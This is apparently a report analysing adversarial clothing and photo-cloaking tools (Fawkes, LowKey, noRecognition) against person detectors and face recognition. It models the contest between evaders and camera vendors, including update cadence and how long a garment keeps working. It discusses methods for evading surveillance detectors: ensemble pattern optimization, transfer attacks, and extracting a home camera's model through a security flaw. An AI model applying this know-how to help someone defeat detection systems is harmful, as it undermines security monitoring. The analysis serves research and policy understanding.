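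Real frames aren't independent, because the pattern works better from some angles than from others. With the ensemble clothes, every defended model missed the wearer in more than 80% of frames when the wearer faced the camera, and most detected the wearer best from the side. A person who walks straight toward a camera over a gate therefore has a better chance of going undetected than this calculation suggests, and a person who crosses its field of view has a worse one.

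The vendor's best reply also depends on the camera's distance from the wearer. Most defenses detected the actors more often as they moved farther away, especially LGS and UDF beyond six meters. AdvOD didn't improve, probably because it is weaker on small figures. It is the best reply at four meters, but it may not be for a camera on a tall mast.

### Hedging across known defenses

An evader who optimizes one pattern against several models is *hedging*. The ensemble clothes hid their wearers from each of the seven defenses left out of the optimization in at least 69.53% of frames. However, those seven defenses are all add-ons to the undefended detector, which the evader did target. AdvOD is the only model in the table from a different training run, so the table covers few of the vendor's possible responses.

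Other tests show that hedging also works across detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, a pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone hid people from YOLOv11 in 50.28% of rendered test images and from Cascade R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, in 40.06%. A pattern computed on several detectors raised these figures to 76.01% and 70.35%. The clothes in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* also fooled detectors not used to compute the pattern more often when it was computed on several models.

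Computing the pattern on a hardened model also seems to help. The clothes made for AdvOD still scored 67.97% against the undefended detector, while clothes made for the undefended detector hardly worked against AdvOD. Bayer and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when they alternated between making patches and retraining the detector. They tested the patches from each round on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors not used in the rounds. When the retraining included all earlier patches, patches made against later versions of the detector tended to work better against the ordinary detectors, although the trend was uneven.

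An older study on photographs, *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017), finds a similarly small disadvantage to moving first. It describes a game between a person who posts photos and someone who runs recognition software on them. The person posting changes the pixels slightly so that the software misidentifies the face, and the opponent tries to undo the change by shifting, cropping or blurring the photo or adding noise. The software recognized 87.8% of the faces in unaltered photos.

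Oh and colleagues measured recognition for six kinds of change against six countermeasures. A user who has to commit to one kind first can keep recognition at or below 8.6%. If the recognizer commits first, its best choice is blurring, and the user can then reduce recognition to 5.8%. Recognition is therefore 2.8 percentage points higher when the user commits first.

Their table also shows what happens when the user doesn't know all the options. A user who had never thought of added noise would choose the same kind of change and expect at most 5.8% recognition, but the recognizer would add noise and get 8.6%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't do much about strategies the user doesn't know, and that either side may gain new ones as technology improves. They also assume that the recognizer keeps the same network throughout.

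### The model that is missing from the table

Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain any model on the clothes they made. A vendor who moves after seeing the ensemble clothes can photograph them and train an eleventh model instead of choosing among the existing ten. If that model missed the wearer in only 10% of frames, the ensemble clothes' success rate would drop from 64.84% to 10%. The clothes made for AdvOD would then be the evader's best first choice, at no more than 46.88%, until the vendor trained on those as well.

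The evader's side of the table is incomplete too, because nobody made clothes to evade IDBD. If such clothes hid the wearer from IDBD in more than 76.56% of frames, and the rest of the table stayed the same, the vendor's best first move would be AdvOD. An evader who moved second would then be hidden in 76.56% of frames, and the evader's loss from moving first would rise to 11.72 points. So 64.84% is probably too high for the evader who moves first, and 69.53% is probably too low for the one who moves second. Both errors would make the loss look smaller than it is.

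The best available figures for how much the wearer could lose by moving first when the detector is retrained come from the patch retraining by Lee and colleagues described earlier. The gap between the patches that YOLOv5 had learned and new ones computed against it was about 43 points, nine times the gap for the clothes. But these patches were large squares pasted into photographs, and a garment may behave differently.

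Bayer and colleagues measured a partial recovery, which is some reason to expect less, although resisting new patches is harder than learning to recognize one printed shirt. They couldn't say whether the contest would settle or continue indefinitely.

The vendor may not need to see the clothes, since any software update leaves the evader with a transfer attack. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) relies on the same effect when a model has leaked. The owner replaces it with a new version, and the attacker has only the old one.

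A vendor that can add a filter but can't retrain its detector would do best with IDBD, among the defenses in the table, against clothes made for the undefended detector. The wearer would go undetected in 25.00% of frames, compared with 5.47% with AdvOD. The game assumes that the vendor cares only about S. A real vendor would also consider, for example, that SAC and UDF made the detector worse at finding people in harmless patterned clothes.

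### Searching old recordings with new models

Everything so far concerns the model that is running when the evader walks past. If the operator keeps the recording, it can search it again later with other models. Suppose it runs T models, m₁ to m_T, on the same recording. The wearer stays undetected in a frame only if all of them miss, so the share of such frames is at most

min over t of S(g, m_t)

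Every additional model can only lower this share. An old model that found the wearer also still counts, because the operator keeps its results.

If a 128-frame video shows someone wearing clothes made to evade the undefended detector, that detector would find the wearer in 5 frames on the day of the recording. A year later, the operator could run AdvOD on the same video and find the wearer in 121 frames, and the wearer can't change the clothes in the video.

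Running both models helps less against the ensemble clothes. AdvOD missed the wearer in 83 frames and IDBD in 89. If IDBD missed every frame that AdvOD missed, the two together would miss 83 frames. If their misses overlapped as little as possible, they would miss 44, or 34% of the video. Zhang and colleagues don't report which frames each model missed, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range.

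Police already run new software on recorded images, at least to search for faces. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) defines retrospective facial recognition as a search made after an event as part of a criminal investigation. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, the images come from sources such as security cameras, phones and social media, and police compare them with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records.

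The number of such searches depends on how good the software is. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports 3,360 searches of the national database in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and, after an upgrade of the search algorithm, 85,000 in 2022. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* gives more than 250,000 for 2024 and reports that the police inspectorate wants forces to search the databases before closing any investigation.

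These figures count face searches, which usually begin with a picture that an investigator has already found. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector doesn't stop an investigator from seeing them. The shirt matters more when software picks out the parts of a recording that people then watch. Forensic Focus' *CCTV Review Under Pressure* (2026) presents a Semantics 21 product that reduces hours of video from street, body-worn and dashboard cameras to the relevant moments. If its person detector misses the wearer, they may not appear in any of those moments. But a later version may find them, and the recording still shows their uncovered face.

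### Fawkes and LowKey

People who post altered photographs face the same problem, and researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. Some companies collect photos from the web to build face recognition systems. *Fawkes* and *LowKey* are free tools that make almost invisible changes to a photo before its owner posts it. The changes make recognition software associate the owner with features that their face doesn't have, so when a security camera later takes an ordinary picture of them, the software should match it to somebody else. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and LowKey followed in January 2021.

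Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that altering photos before posting them can't protect users for long. Once a company has copied a photo, the user can't alter that copy, but the company can keep changing its software. In their version of the game, the user posts new photos each round, and the company may train on everything it has collected so far. If the company learns in round ten how to cope with the tool that people used in round three, it can go back to the photos from round three and ignore all the later ones. Faces change slowly enough that old photos can identify people for years.

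They tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, a different celebrity played the user, who altered every photo the company had collected of them. For each new picture, the software looked for the closest match among the collected photos. The tools worked against an ordinary recognition model, with the software misidentifying the users in 55% to 77% of new pictures, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their photos.

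Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tested how the company could respond. They ran the tools on photos of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognize each face with and without the alteration. The model then made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anyone else. The company would only need to be able to run the tools, not know how they worked. The researchers point out that this is much easier than adversarial training, because the user has already committed to one attack.

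They also trained a separate model to recognize altered photos. It caught 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

A company can even defeat these tools by waiting for better software. The original version of Fawkes worked only against the one model its developers targeted. An updated version from April 2021 fooled several standard models but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month LowKey came out. None of these models had been trained on images altered by the tools. CLIP is still vulnerable to attacks designed for it, so somebody could update the tools again, but that wouldn't protect photos already posted. The new Fawkes completely fooled one model when used alone, but that model had an error rate of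 only 6% when a user had altered half their photos with the old version and half with the new one.

To check whether this decline extends beyond faces, they altered ordinary photographs to fool four leading image classifiers from 2015. The alterations worked well on other classifiers of that time but hardly at all on much later ones. This is the most relevant result for a printed shirt, since it suggests that attacks fade as models change even if nobody defends against them. But the alterations were faint noise, and a bold pattern covering the whole body may last longer. AdvTexture, from 2022, still worked well in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, although they tested it on YOLOv5, a detector from 2020.

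Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were limited to curated photos with the faces already aligned, and to one person using the tools at a time. On the other hand, their users altered all their photos, which few real people manage, and a single unaltered photo online weakened the protection considerably.

More recent results mostly agree. *AuraMask* (2026), which presents a rival tool, reports 100% recognition accuracy on unaltered photos. Fawkes at its strongest setting reduced accuracy to 86.4% for the recognition model ArcFace and 99.7% for VGGFace, while LowKey left both at about 97%. FaceNet, an older model, fell to about 50% with either tool. The best of AuraMask's filters reduced accuracy to between 1% and 10% on all three models, but it protected less well when the other side had a photo altered with the same filter.

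Some developers now try to anticipate the company's later moves. The tool in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) trains against a simulated opponent that tries to restore the original photo. This is hedging again, and it protects the user only against the kinds of restoration the developers included.

### Posted photographs and recorded clothing

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues don't apply their argument to clothing. They write that attacks in which people alter their appearance in front of the camera, such as the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues, instead favor the attacker, because the defender has to commit to a model and the attacker can adapt to it.

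For live video, the order of moves depends on whether the evader's shirt or the vendor's model is newer. An evader who can study the model moves last on the day they choose a shirt, but loses that position when the vendor installs an update and they are still wearing the same shirt. They can get the last move back by buying another shirt.

This is why the vendor needs to keep up with new tools and the company in the photo game doesn't. Old photos of a face are good enough to recognize its owner today, so the company needs only one successful defense. The vendor's detector has to find people who walk past the camera tomorrow, and one trained on last year's shirt may fail against this year's. The arms race that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues rule out for photographs can therefore continue on live video.

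The same argument applies almost unchanged to recordings. The garment in a video is as fixed as the pixels in a copied photo, so the vendor can run every later model on it. Waiting also works, because only one of those models has to find this person in this garment, even if none of them works well against adversarial clothing in general.

But the evader loses less. A company that breaks the protection of somebody's photos can recognize that person wherever a camera sees them. An operator who breaks the protection of a shirt learns that a person was in one place at one time, and needs the face or something else to identify them. One unaltered photo can also undo the protection of all the others, but going out in ordinary clothes on Monday doesn't reveal where the evader was on Tuesday.

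Combining two models is also easier in face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran their most accurate model first, and used a more robust one only when the first model's match had low confidence. This kept the accuracy on ordinary pictures and sent fewer than 2% of them through both models. A person detector may miss somebody without any sign of uncertainty, so a vendor would probably have to run both detectors on every frame. Doubling the computation matters for live video, but hardly matters for a recording from one evening.

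The operator can search a recording again only if it still exists. Photos a company has copied from the web can stay in its collection indefinitely, but police forces delete some of what their cameras record. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) reports that the live face recognition system in Cambridgeshire automatically deletes the images of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert. A later version of that system therefore can't go back and identify someone the current one missed, unless another camera on the same street was also recording.

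## How quickly installed cameras receive new models

An operator that keeps its recordings can run newer models on them at any time. On live video, a vendor's response to a new adversarial shirt can take effect only once the updated model is running on the camera the wearer walks past. The *update cadence* is how often vendors and operators replace the models on installed cameras. There is little public evidence about it, and most of that concerns face recognition or security fixes.

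### From a published design to a camera on a pole

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, unveiled noRecognition, a line of patterned clothes. The blogger rawveg (2026) reports in *The Camouflage Hoodie* that by 4 September 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for a T-shirt, a hoodie and a neck gaiter. Suppose a vendor wants its cameras to detect people wearing these clothes.

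The vendor first has to notice the design, which is easy in this case. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how Swearingen and Donut Media, a car channel, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, an American company best known for license plate readers. Swearingen said the pattern worked. A design that nobody publicizes is much harder to notice, because the software doesn't log a person it misses. The vendor would hear of it only if somebody watched the footage and noticed that the software had drawn no box around the person.

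Next the vendor needs pictures. It can order the clothes and film them, although Fast Company Middle East reports that noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train on them. The vendor's own detector could normally propose the boxes around people, but it misses the wearer, so workers have to draw them. Flock has a workforce for this kind of job, since it relies on gig workers abroad to train its algorithms, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build Its Surveillance AI*. Footage from customers' cameras would be more realistic than film of employees in a parking lot, but customers may not want to share it for this purpose.

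Retraining is probably the fastest step, unless the vendor licenses its detector from another company and has to wait for that company to act. Li and colleagues needed 44 hours on eight graphics cards to train a detector with PBCAT, and fine-tuning an existing detector on pictures of one shirt should take less time.

Checking whether a new model has lost accuracy can take longer than training it. Suppose the installed model misses 5.0% of ordinary pedestrians, and the vendor wants to know whether the new one misses 5.1%. If the vendor tested each model on different pedestrians, it would need about 380,000 per model to distinguish that difference from chance. Testing both on the same pedestrians reduces the total to roughly 40,000, if the models disagree about one pedestrian in a hundred. Someone has to label all of these pedestrians, and the footage has to include night and rain as well as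 clear daylight.

The vendor may then decide that detecting a few shirt wearers isn't worth even a small loss of accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect the same reluctance in face recognition, where their most robust model was slightly less accurate on ordinary photos than the best models.

If the new model passes, the vendor may well hold it for the next scheduled version instead of releasing it alone. Then somebody has to install it, and how hard that is depends on where the analysis takes place.

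### Camera chip, local server and cloud

Some cameras analyze video on their own chip. This suits cameras like Flock's, which Contrary Research's *Flock Safety* describes as running on solar power with a mobile data link, because sending continuous video would use a lot of power and data. The same profile also describes Flock's cloud-based video analytics, so the cameras probably pick out images that servers then analyze further.

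When cameras analyze video on their own chips, each one needs a copy of the new model. The download is small, perhaps ten megabytes for a compressed detector. But the vendor has to convert the model for each type of chip in the cameras it has sold and test every version, because compression can change what a model detects. Cameras that are offline when the update goes out keep the old model until they reconnect.

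The chip also limits which defenses the vendor can use. Adversarial training only changes the weights, so the hardened model runs as fast as the old one. The wavelet filter and ObjectSeeker's masked copies need extra computing, which is unlikely to fit on a chip chosen years ago to run one small detector. A new architecture may not fit either, but the vendor can retrain the old one on pictures of an adversarial shirt.

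A local server, in a police station or a shop's back room, can analyze the video from many cameras. Installing a new model on it changes the detector for all of them, including cameras too old to run any model themselves. The delay usually comes from the operator, whose staff may have to install the software themselves, perhaps on a network they deliberately keep off the internet. They will want to do it when a failure won't leave the control room without video.

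A vendor can replace a cloud model for all its customers in an afternoon, possibly without their knowledge. It may choose not to, because customers who have built their own software around a model dislike unexpected changes. Microsoft's cloud service offers three face detection models, and the oldest is still the default. Developers have to change the setting to get the models released in May 2019 and February 2021, even though Microsoft describes them as better on small, blurry and side-view faces.

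Face recognition is harder to update than detection. According to Microsoft's *Specify a face recognition model*, a stored list of faces works only with the model the customer chose when creating it. Moving to a newer model means creating new lists, because the numbers that two models compute from the same face aren't comparable. NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider, has a similar rule. Its *AI Service > Face Recognition > Release Notes* list a more accurate model in March 2022, which NHN Cloud applies automatically only to groups of faces that customers create from then on.

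A person detector stores no faces, so a vendor can replace it without this work. Person detection, which adversarial clothing attacks, is therefore easier to keep up to date than face recognition.

### Model files and firmware on installed cameras

Swearingen also examined the software on real cameras. According to rawveg, the model file from a Flock camera is called flock_yoloV5.tflite. The .tflite extension stands for TensorFlow Lite, a format for running models on phones and other small devices, which fits with the analysis running on the camera itself. YOLOv5 dates from 2020, so in 2026 the camera was apparently using a six-year-old design.

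The file name suggests that Flock hasn't moved to a newer architecture on that device, perhaps because the chip suits the old one. We can't tell from the name when Flock last trained the model, because a vendor can retrain YOLOv5 every month to recognize the latest adversarial shirts without renaming the file.

Accounts of the other models that Swearingen tested differ slightly. TechSpot describes all 11 as open-source algorithms, while hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell*, a blog summary of the research, says they include production models. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a company can build a product on an open-source design.

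The model is also separate from the *firmware*, the basic software that starts the camera, connects it to the network and lets people log in. A vendor can fix a security hole in the firmware without changing the detector, so a fully patched camera may still run a detector from 2020. When a server does the analysis, a camera with firmware that nobody has patched for years can send its video to a model the vendor installed yesterday.

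Flock's public statements about updates are mostly about security. In response to a researcher's list of flaws, Flock Safety (2025) said that it owns and maintains the devices, that it will fix the problems through hardware and software updates, and that customers don't need to do anything. Flock therefore controls the whole fleet and can update its software, which gives it a big advantage over a vendor whose customers must install updates themselves. The statement doesn't mention detection models.

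Where customers do have to install updates, many don't. In September 2021 the Chinese camera maker Hikvision released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders take over its cameras. Eleven months later the security company Cyfirma sampled 285,000 Hikvision devices reachable from the internet and estimated that about 80,000, or 28%, were still vulnerable. Owners who leave such a dangerous flaw unfixed are unlikely to hurry to install a better detector. But the sample includes only internet-reachable devices, which are probably worse maintained than a city's police cameras. The estimate also concerns firmware, and some of those cameras may have had no person detector.

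Vendors also stop supporting old cameras eventually. A camera that does its own analysis then keeps its last model until somebody replaces the hardware.

### When a new model needs a new test

An accuracy test applies to the software version and settings tested. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested two police forces' live face recognition in 2023, it tested one version of software from the Japanese company NEC and reported results for particular match thresholds. If the police install a new model, the old error rates may no longer hold. The old threshold may not work either, because a score of 0.6 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.6 from another.

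Public tests can therefore lag behind the product. Paravision, an American face recognition company, announced a fourth generation of its software that made up to 36% fewer errors in the company's own benchmarks than the version it had last submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. After NIST tested the new generation, Paravision (2021) reported a reduction of 25% to 30%. Until then, buyers who looked up the official results would have found the error rates of the older version, and had only Paravision's word that the new one was better.

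A small update against one shirt causes the same problem at a smaller scale, because it changes the weights and, strictly speaking, the earlier test no longer covers the model. An operator that takes testing seriously must pay for a new test, trust the vendor's internal one, or skip the update. More careful testing delays the update, so the old shirt works for longer. A vendor can combine a year's updates into one release so that the operator tests only once, but the first shirt then works for most of that year.

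### Whether vendors retrain on published designs

None of the big camera companies most often named in this context, including Flock, Axon, Hikvision, Verkada and Huawei, seems to have said publicly that it retrained a detector on a published garment. It is documented that detectors can be retrained on publicized designs, but not that vendors do this. The PBCAT paper, which Huawei employees co-wrote, describes a research method rather than the company's cameras.

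A vendor's silence is weak evidence of whether it has trained on a particular shirt. A vendor has little to gain from announcing that it has, since it would be admitting that the shirt had worked and prompting the shirt's owners to buy a different one.

Flock's marketing chief told IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, that Flock's devices are paired with machine learning software that "learns and improves over time". The statement includes no schedule or reference to adversarial patterns. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because Flock has refused to sell its products to IPVM, even at full price. Driving the patterned Yaris past the same Flock camera every month would be a cheap way to check whether its detection improves, at least for cars.

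At least one other vendor has tested its software on a published design. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, a Russian face recognition company, sent it videos in which its algorithms easily identified people wearing clothes by the Italian label Cap_able. This doesn't show that NtechLab retrained its algorithms. The clothes leave the face uncovered, so face recognition may have worked from the start.

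Clearview AI, which built its face recognition database from photos on the web, came closest to describing retraining. According to Built In Chicago's *UChicago Researchers Made a Photo-Editing Tool That Hides Your Identity*, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the *New York Times* in 2020 that Fawkes did not interfere with Clearview's algorithm. He also told the newspaper that Clearview could use Fawkes to improve its model, but he didn't claim that it had.

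Vendors do retrain for ordinary things that people wear. In *New mask-tolerant matching algorithm and age estimator boost accuracy levels* (February 2021), Cognitec credits new neural network training and a new face finder with making its software more robust to masks, and its managing director says the global situation spurred the work. The announcement came about a year after the pandemic had made masks common in much of the world. Microsoft's 2021 recognition model also handles masked faces better than its predecessors.

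The year one vendor took to respond to masks is a useful comparison, though other vendors may have been faster. Masks affected nearly every customer of every face recognition company, and pictures of masked people were easy to find or simulate. A vendor has far less reason to hurry over a shirt with about a thousand owners, unless people are wearing it to break into customers' warehouses.

### Fawkes and Microsoft's face service

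The best-documented case of a commercial system becoming resistant to a published evasion tool involves altered photographs. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced the tool, which protected users in all of the paper's tests against the face recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. Within about six months of its release, the tool had stopped working against Microsoft's service.

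Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, took 101 photos of one of themselves and altered 70 of them with Fawkes. They trained a model on these and photos of 40 other people using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, then tested it on the 31 photos they had not altered. It identified the right person in all 31 at every strength of alteration. Its average confidence fell from 96.6% when they trained it on unaltered photos to 79.3% with the strongest alteration.

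Janssen and Carton tested only one face, and they didn't test the service before it changed. The Fawkes team could compare the service before and after the change. On 28 January 2021, the team reported a significant change to the model behind Azure's service, in a statement that Janssen and Carton quote. The team noted general improvements, and its experiments also seemed to indicate that Microsoft had trained the service against the released version of Fawkes.

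The developers were less sure a few months later. Emily Wenger, who led the project with Shawn Shan, told *MIT Technology Review* that the service had "suddenly somehow" become robust to their images and added, "We don't know what happened." The article, *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, suggests that Microsoft may have changed its algorithm, or that the model may have been exposed to so many altered photos that it learned to recognize the faces in them.

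The second could happen without anyone at Microsoft thinking about Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that many users will have both altered and unaltered photos online, because they forgot some or a friend posted one. A model that trains on both learns that they show the same person, as it would if a company retrained it on purpose. The first could also be an accident, if Microsoft had moved to a better model. Later accounts tend to drop this uncertainty. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the episode as evidence of adversarial training in Azure, to which the researchers promptly responded with a patch.

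Microsoft's service changed within six months of the popular tool's release. The tool's developers took about three months to catch up, releasing a version in April 2021 that worked against Azure again. They last updated the tool in May 2022. Both sides could replace software on their own computers. A vendor with models in thousands of installed cameras would probably need longer than Microsoft did, and the owner of an adversarial shirt can't update it.

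Pedestrian detectors are also less likely than face recognition services to adapt by accident. Azure may have received photos of Fawkes users labeled with their own names, but nobody labels the pedestrians a detector misses unless the vendor pays people to search ordinary footage for them.

### How long a garment keeps working

Without measured cadences, we can only work out what different cadences would mean. Let h be the chance that in a given month a camera receives an update that defeats the garment. If this chance is the same every month, the garment still works on that camera after t months with probability

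(1 − h)ᵗ

If a camera has a 10% chance each month of receiving a model that defeats the garment, the probability that the garment still works after a year is 0.9¹² = 0.28. It has an even chance of lasting about six and a half months.

The 10% is only an illustration. It would hold, for example, if the camera got a new model every five months on average and half of the new models defeated the garment. With one new model a year and the same one-half chance of defeat, h would be about 4% and the garment would last the year with probability 0.60.

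On a route past several cameras, the garment has to work on all of them, since one updated camera is enough to detect the wearer. With n cameras that receive their updates independently, the probability is (1 − h)ⁿᵗ. After one year:

| Monthly chance of a defeating update | One camera | Three cameras | Ten cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 9% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 28% | 2% | less than 0.001% |

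Even if a vendor updates its cameras slowly, someone who passes ten of them on the way to work is likely to be detected within a year. If each camera has a 2% chance per month of receiving a model that detects the garment, the garment will probably evade any one camera for a year, but it has only a 9% chance of evading all ten.

However, cameras from the same vendor don't receive updates independently. If one company runs all ten from the cloud and changes the model on a single day, the garment works on all of them or on none. The probability that it still works on all ten after a year, at 10% a month, is then 28% instead of nearly zero. The probability therefore depends on how many groups of cameras receive updates separately. Somebody who walks past cameras run by a city, a shop and a railway company faces perhaps three groups, however many cameras each has.

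The monthly chance won't be constant either. It is probably higher in the months after a design appears in the news, then falls if the vendor loses interest. An update can even make an old garment work again if the vendor has dropped its design from the training set, as Bayer and colleagues saw with patches.

Unmaintained cameras change the long-run result most. Suppose three cameras in ten never receive a new model, and the rest each have the 10% monthly chance of getting one. After three years, the garment would still work on 32% of all cameras, almost all of them unmaintained, compared with 2% under the simple formula. Someone who passes three unrelated cameras would have about a 3% chance of evading all of them, instead of 0.001%.

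## What each side can see of the other

Someone who buys an adversarial shirt usually can't find out when a camera on their route gets a new detection model, or which model it ran before. The vendor knows both, but it may not know that the shirt exists or that anybody has worn it past one of its cameras.

### What the evader doesn't know

An evader would most like to know which detection model a system uses. iHLS's *Now You Can Bypass Camera Surveillance* quotes Wiebe Van Ranst, who helped make the 2019 cardboard patch. He didn't expect adapting the patch to surveillance systems on the market to be too hard, but said that for the moment the attacker also had to know which detector was in use. At Kottbusser Tor, the public doesn't even know who made the software.

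The name YOLOv5 identifies only an architecture, meaning an arrangement of layers. Two companies that train it on different pictures end up with different weights, so a pattern computed on one company's version may fail on the other's, or on the same company's next version.

The evader doesn't know the confidence threshold either, and the operator can change it at any time without telling anybody.

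The same shirt may work at one end of a street and fail at the other, because a detector's confidence also depends on the scene. According to TheTVDB's abstract of *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots*, a 2024 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, the speakers tested five detectors in a lab and in morning, afternoon and night light, and showed that confidence changes with a pedestrian's distance, angle and height in the picture. If a shirt lowers the confidence score by 0.3 and the detection threshold is 0.5, it hides someone who would otherwise score 0.7 but not someone who would score 0.9.

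The evader's biggest disadvantage is not knowing whether the garment worked, because a street camera gives no visible sign when its software detects a person. The evader can test the shirt on their own camera, but a few successes prove little. A shirt that hides its wearer on only 74% of walks still has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row, and results from the evader's camera may not carry over to the one on the street.

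### What the vendor doesn't know

The vendor can't train on a design that nobody has shown in public, so the noRecognition project keeps its best patterns off the internet. The vendor also lacks labels for the people its detector missed, because the software doesn't log them.

A vendor could pay workers to search random footage for people the detector missed, but this would be slow. If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears an adversarial shirt, the workers would have to check about 300,000 pedestrians to have a 95% chance of finding one.

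The vendor can get clues more easily from its own software. A detector computes scores even for the boxes it discards, so the vendor could save those that fell just short of the threshold and have somebody look at them. The vendor could also look for people the detector loses in the middle of an empty pavement and finds again two seconds later. But neither clue helps if the pattern keeps the score near zero the whole time the wearer is in view.

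A second kind of sensor would still help in that case. If a thermal camera registers a warm, upright shape where the ordinary camera's detector has drawn no box, the vendor has found a probable miss and knows where the box belongs. RAND, an American research institute that advises the military, recommends combining sensors because a pattern designed for one may not work on another. Nobody seems to have published whether camera vendors collect such clues.

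RAND thinks attacks that hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, partly because the attacker needs knowledge that is hard to get. That argument is good for military equipment but weaker for a home camera that the evader can buy and take apart. RAND also notes that cheaper tricks often work better. Bill Swearingen, who runs noRecognition, makes a similar point when people worry that criminals will use his patterns: "They can already wear masks," he says in *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026).

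### Computing a pattern on public models

An evader who can't get the camera's model can train a pattern on public models and hope it transfers. Van Ranst wanted a patch that would work on several detectors at once. Wu, Lim and colleagues tried this the same year in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). They trained patterns to suppress the objectness scores of single detectors and groups of detectors, then measured how well the patterns worked on other detectors, photo collections and classes of object. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea in their ensemble clothes.

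The ensemble clothes also let us estimate how much an evader gains from knowing which model a camera runs. Suppose the evader knows it is either the undefended Faster R-CNN or AdvOD, the version trained on faint noise, but not which. The ensemble clothes hid their wearers from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames, exactly as often as clothes made for that detector alone. Against AdvOD they succeeded in 64.84% of frames, compared with 76.56% for clothes made for AdvOD. The evader should therefore wear the ensemble clothes, which lose nothing against the undefended detector and about 12 percentage points against AdvOD. If the two detectors are equally likely, knowing the model would raise the evader's average success rate by only about six points.

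The loss is this small only because the evader had both models to compute the pattern on. Someone who had never considered adversarial training would have made clothes for the undefended detector, and those hardly worked against AdvOD. The videos of people in front of a PBCAT-trained detector also suggest that attacks made for other models largely fail on detectors trained like this.

The evader's easiest response is to add a hardened detector to the group used to design the clothing, since the PBCAT code is public. But a vendor using PBCAT would train its own detector on its own pictures, perhaps with a different backbone. Zhang and colleagues tested only one adversarially trained model, so we don't know how well clothing designed to fool one such detector works on another.

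Current attacks also transfer poorly from convolutional detectors, which include most of those in this report, to transformer detectors. A vendor that switched to a transformer for better accuracy might therefore defeat many existing shirts by accident, if its cameras had chips fast enough to run it.

Face recognition may be somewhat easier for the evader in this respect. Borsukiewicz (2026) proposes patterns for the face, partly because users find adversarial clothes and glasses hard to reproduce. The paper reports that these patterns transfer between recognition models in simulation.

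### The model inside a Wyze camera

An evader can avoid some of this guesswork by studying a camera they own. The best-documented example concerns the Wyze Cam, an inexpensive home camera that detects people with a model on the device. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) of HiddenLayer, a company that tests the security of AI systems, examined three versions of the camera. They used a security flaw to access the software on cameras they had bought. Wyze had already fixed the flaw in one version, but it reappeared in a newer one, and Wyze fixed it there after the team reported it.

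With this access, the team could run any picture through the camera's own detector and read the score, whereas an ordinary owner sees only whether the camera sent an alert. If a pattern lowers the wearer's score from 0.81 to 0.62, that helps someone trying to design a better pattern, but with an alert threshold of 0.5 the owner gets an alert either way.

The Wyze camera's threshold was 0.5. Its model recognized people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces, but it did not report a person when it detected only a face.

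The team then held printed photographs of other things in front of a person. With a picture of a car, the camera detected a vehicle with a confidence of 0.87 and no person. When the team digitally covered the car in the same image, the camera detected the person at 0.82. A picture of a dog lowered the person's score to 0.45, just under the alert threshold, and covering the dog raised it to 0.81. Because the covered versions still blocked part of the body, they show that the picture caused the miss, not simply the obstruction.

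None of these pictures made a usable disguise. Their effect changed with the distance and angle at which the team held them, and the team called them too temperamental for a real attack. But the team had not optimized the pictures against the model, and a pattern optimized with the same access would probably have done better.

A model extracted from a purchased camera can also go out of date. The Wyze cameras downloaded their detection software from the manufacturer, so Wyze could presumably replace it with another download. The evader would then have to extract the new version from their own camera and hope that the neighbor's camera had received the same one.

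### Swearingen's digital tests

Swearingen's noRecognition, the clothing project described earlier, combines public models with at least one taken from a real camera. He started it after hesitating to attend a protest where cameras might log him. Wilmore reports that the search would have taken seven years on his home computer, and that a regional startup program built him a computer that could finish in three months.

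Swearingen's software takes pictures of people in plain clothes, replaces only a garment, such as a green shirt, with a generated pattern, and runs the detectors on the result. Sometimes only the face detector fails, and sometimes the person detector fails too. According to TechSpot, he first tried to beat one open-source detector at a time and later built a model that learns from each failed attempt. By August 2026 he had run about 31 million tests.

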